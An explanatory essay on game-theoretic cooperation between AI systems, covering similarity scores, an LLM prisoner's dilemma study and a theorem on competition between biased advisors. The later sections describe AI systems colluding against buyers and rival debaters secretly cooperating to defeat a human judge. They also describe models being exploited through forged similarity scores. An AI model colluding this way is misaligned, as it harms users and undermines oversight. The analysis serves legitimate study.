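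Other equilibria are worse. If both companies choose a threshold of 0.5, each program cooperates half the time and each company gets 2, but neither can gain by changing its threshold alone. If both choose 0 or less, the programs always defect.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, any outcome can arise in equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent, and some of these outcomes are very unequal. But suppose the game is symmetric and additively separable, and the measure meets certain conditions, such as treating both players alike and rating copies as most similar. Then the players get equal payoffs in every equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. The companies could therefore use similarity to avoid arguing about who should cooperate more.

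The experiments in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* used neural networks in a more complicated version of the dilemma, where cooperating was hard to learn. When two networks learned only by responding to each other, they generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. The researchers then added a first stage that trained each network to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. In 26 of 28 runs, these networks reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. On average, they got a little over half of the possible gain. They had cooperated almost fully after the first stage, but unlearned some of this when they trained against each other.

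### Similarity scores and language models

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Six always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated once the score reached a threshold between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. The researchers took only ten samples for each decision.

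The models usually explained their choices by their own payoffs and rarely mentioned the total. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice. If b is that probability in the aquifer game, a system that switches from overpumping to cooperating loses 1 for its company but gains an expected 3b, because the other system may switch too. Switching is therefore worthwhile if b is above 1/3. In Kundu and colleagues' game the threshold is 1/2, so most models needed stronger evidence than this calculation requires.

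Some decision theorists reject the calculation because one system's choice doesn't cause the other's. The threshold example avoids this dispute because a company that changes its program also changes the number that the other program reads.

The language models trusted the scores much too readily. Kundu and colleagues told them that some scores came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which don't predict how a player will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B recognised these scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated at a score of 100%. Anyone who could forge a high score might therefore be able to exploit a trusting model.

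The choice of similarity test also matters. When similarity was measured by agreement on moral questions or personality tests, the models achieved about 72% of the possible gain. When it was measured by agreement on very hard exam questions, the similarity scores were low and the models almost always defected. But two models can get different exam questions wrong and still play the prisoner's dilemma identically, so a useful test would have to measure how they behave in situations like the one they are about to face.

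### Competition between differently aligned systems

The remedies so far help systems cooperate. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) instead ask whether a user can benefit from systems that compete. They give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems made by drug companies. Each system's goals include helping patients but also getting the doctor to prescribe its own company's drug.

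Suppose each of two drugs is right for half of all patients. The right drug is worth 10 to a patient and the wrong one 4. System 1 values the patient's benefit, plus 5 if the doctor prescribes drug 1 or minus 5 if the doctor prescribes drug 2. System 2 has the opposite bias. The doctor can't tell which drug a patient needs, but can test both systems and then use the better one.

If system 1 were the only one available, it would always recommend drug 1. Patients would get 7 on average, and the system would get 12 by its own values, compared with 10 for honest advice. But if the doctor followed this advice, system 2 would get only 7 − 5 = 2. System 2 could get 10 by giving honest advice, because the doctor would switch to it. The doctor therefore gets honest advice in every equilibrium, even though neither system has the doctor's values.

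This works because the two biases cancel out, so the average of the systems' utilities equals the patient's benefit. More generally, Collina and colleagues require some weighted average of the systems' utilities, plus a constant, to be within ε of the user's utility for every action and circumstance. Under this condition, a user who tests the systems and chooses the best one does at most 2ε worse in any equilibrium than with a perfectly aligned system.

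If the user did worse than this, switching to the advice of a perfectly aligned system would raise the weighted average of the providers' utilities, so at least one provider would prefer the switch. That provider could cause it alone by offering the better advice and winning the user, so the original situation would not be an equilibrium.

A bias that all the systems share doesn't cancel out. Suppose that, relative to recommending exercise, every drug company's system values prescribing any drug 3 more than the doctor does. The best constant reduces the error to 1.5 in each direction, so ε is 1.5 and the doctor could lose up to 3. Adding systems from more drug companies would not help, but adding one from a company that sells gym memberships might.

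### Why competition doesn't remove every dilemma

The result seems to conflict with the earlier example of two AI agents that drive the quality of a service to 0. Their bonuses always add up to 4, so the average of their utilities is the overall quality plus 2. Humanity's goal therefore lies within the range that the agents span, with ε = 0, but humanity still gets the worst possible service.

The two results are consistent because competition can protect a user who chooses between complete alternatives, but not one who depends on several systems at once. If one drug company offers honest advice, the doctor has everything they need and can ignore its rival. But an agent that raises its part of the service to 7 achieves nothing while the other part stays at 0.

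The theorem also assumes that providers fix their systems' behaviour in advance, that they reach an equilibrium, and that the user can judge the systems accurately. Judging accurately may be especially hard for real users. A doctor, for example, would have to know how patients fared under each system's advice. The theorem covers only one user, or many users with the same values.

Collina and colleagues found some support for the idea that a range of imperfect systems can span a user's values. They used 100 variations of a prompt to produce different sets of film ratings, and compared these with average human ratings. The best weighted combination of sets had at least 70% less error than the best single set, but a simple average had more. In simulated markets with at most six providers and nine possible actions, users generally did better as more providers joined, and a second provider often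 made a large difference.

### Cooperation against outsiders

Methods that help AI systems cooperate can also help them cooperate at other people's expense. For example, when the two grain companies' systems maximise their joint profit, the price rises from 20 to 25 and buyers get 15 units instead of 20. Economists measure buyers' benefit as the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay. That difference falls by 87.5, from 200 to 112.5, while the companies gain only 25 between them. A contract that limits output, or two programs that simulate each other, could have the same effect without any shared values.

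Conitzer and Oesterheld acknowledge that firms' pricing algorithms should generally compete, and that some approaches to AI safety also rely on competition between systems. In one proposal, two systems debate a question in front of a human judge. The debate would be of little use if the systems secretly cooperated. Kundu and colleagues warn that similar agents might collude against users or third parties. Rival firms often use models from the same few developers, so similarity could encourage cooperation in markets where the public depends on competition.

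The condition for beneficial competition helps identify these cases. If a user's utility is exactly a weighted average of the providers' utilities, no change can benefit every provider and hurt the user, so the providers have nothing to gain by colluding. Both grain companies benefit from a higher price and the buyers don't, so the buyers' utility is not a weighted average of the companies' utilities.

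Including the buyers in a common objective would protect them, but the companies would have little reason to accept it. If the systems valued a dollar of benefit equally for everyone, they would produce 30 units and sell them at cost, for 10 each. The buyers' benefit would rise to 450, and the companies would make no profit.
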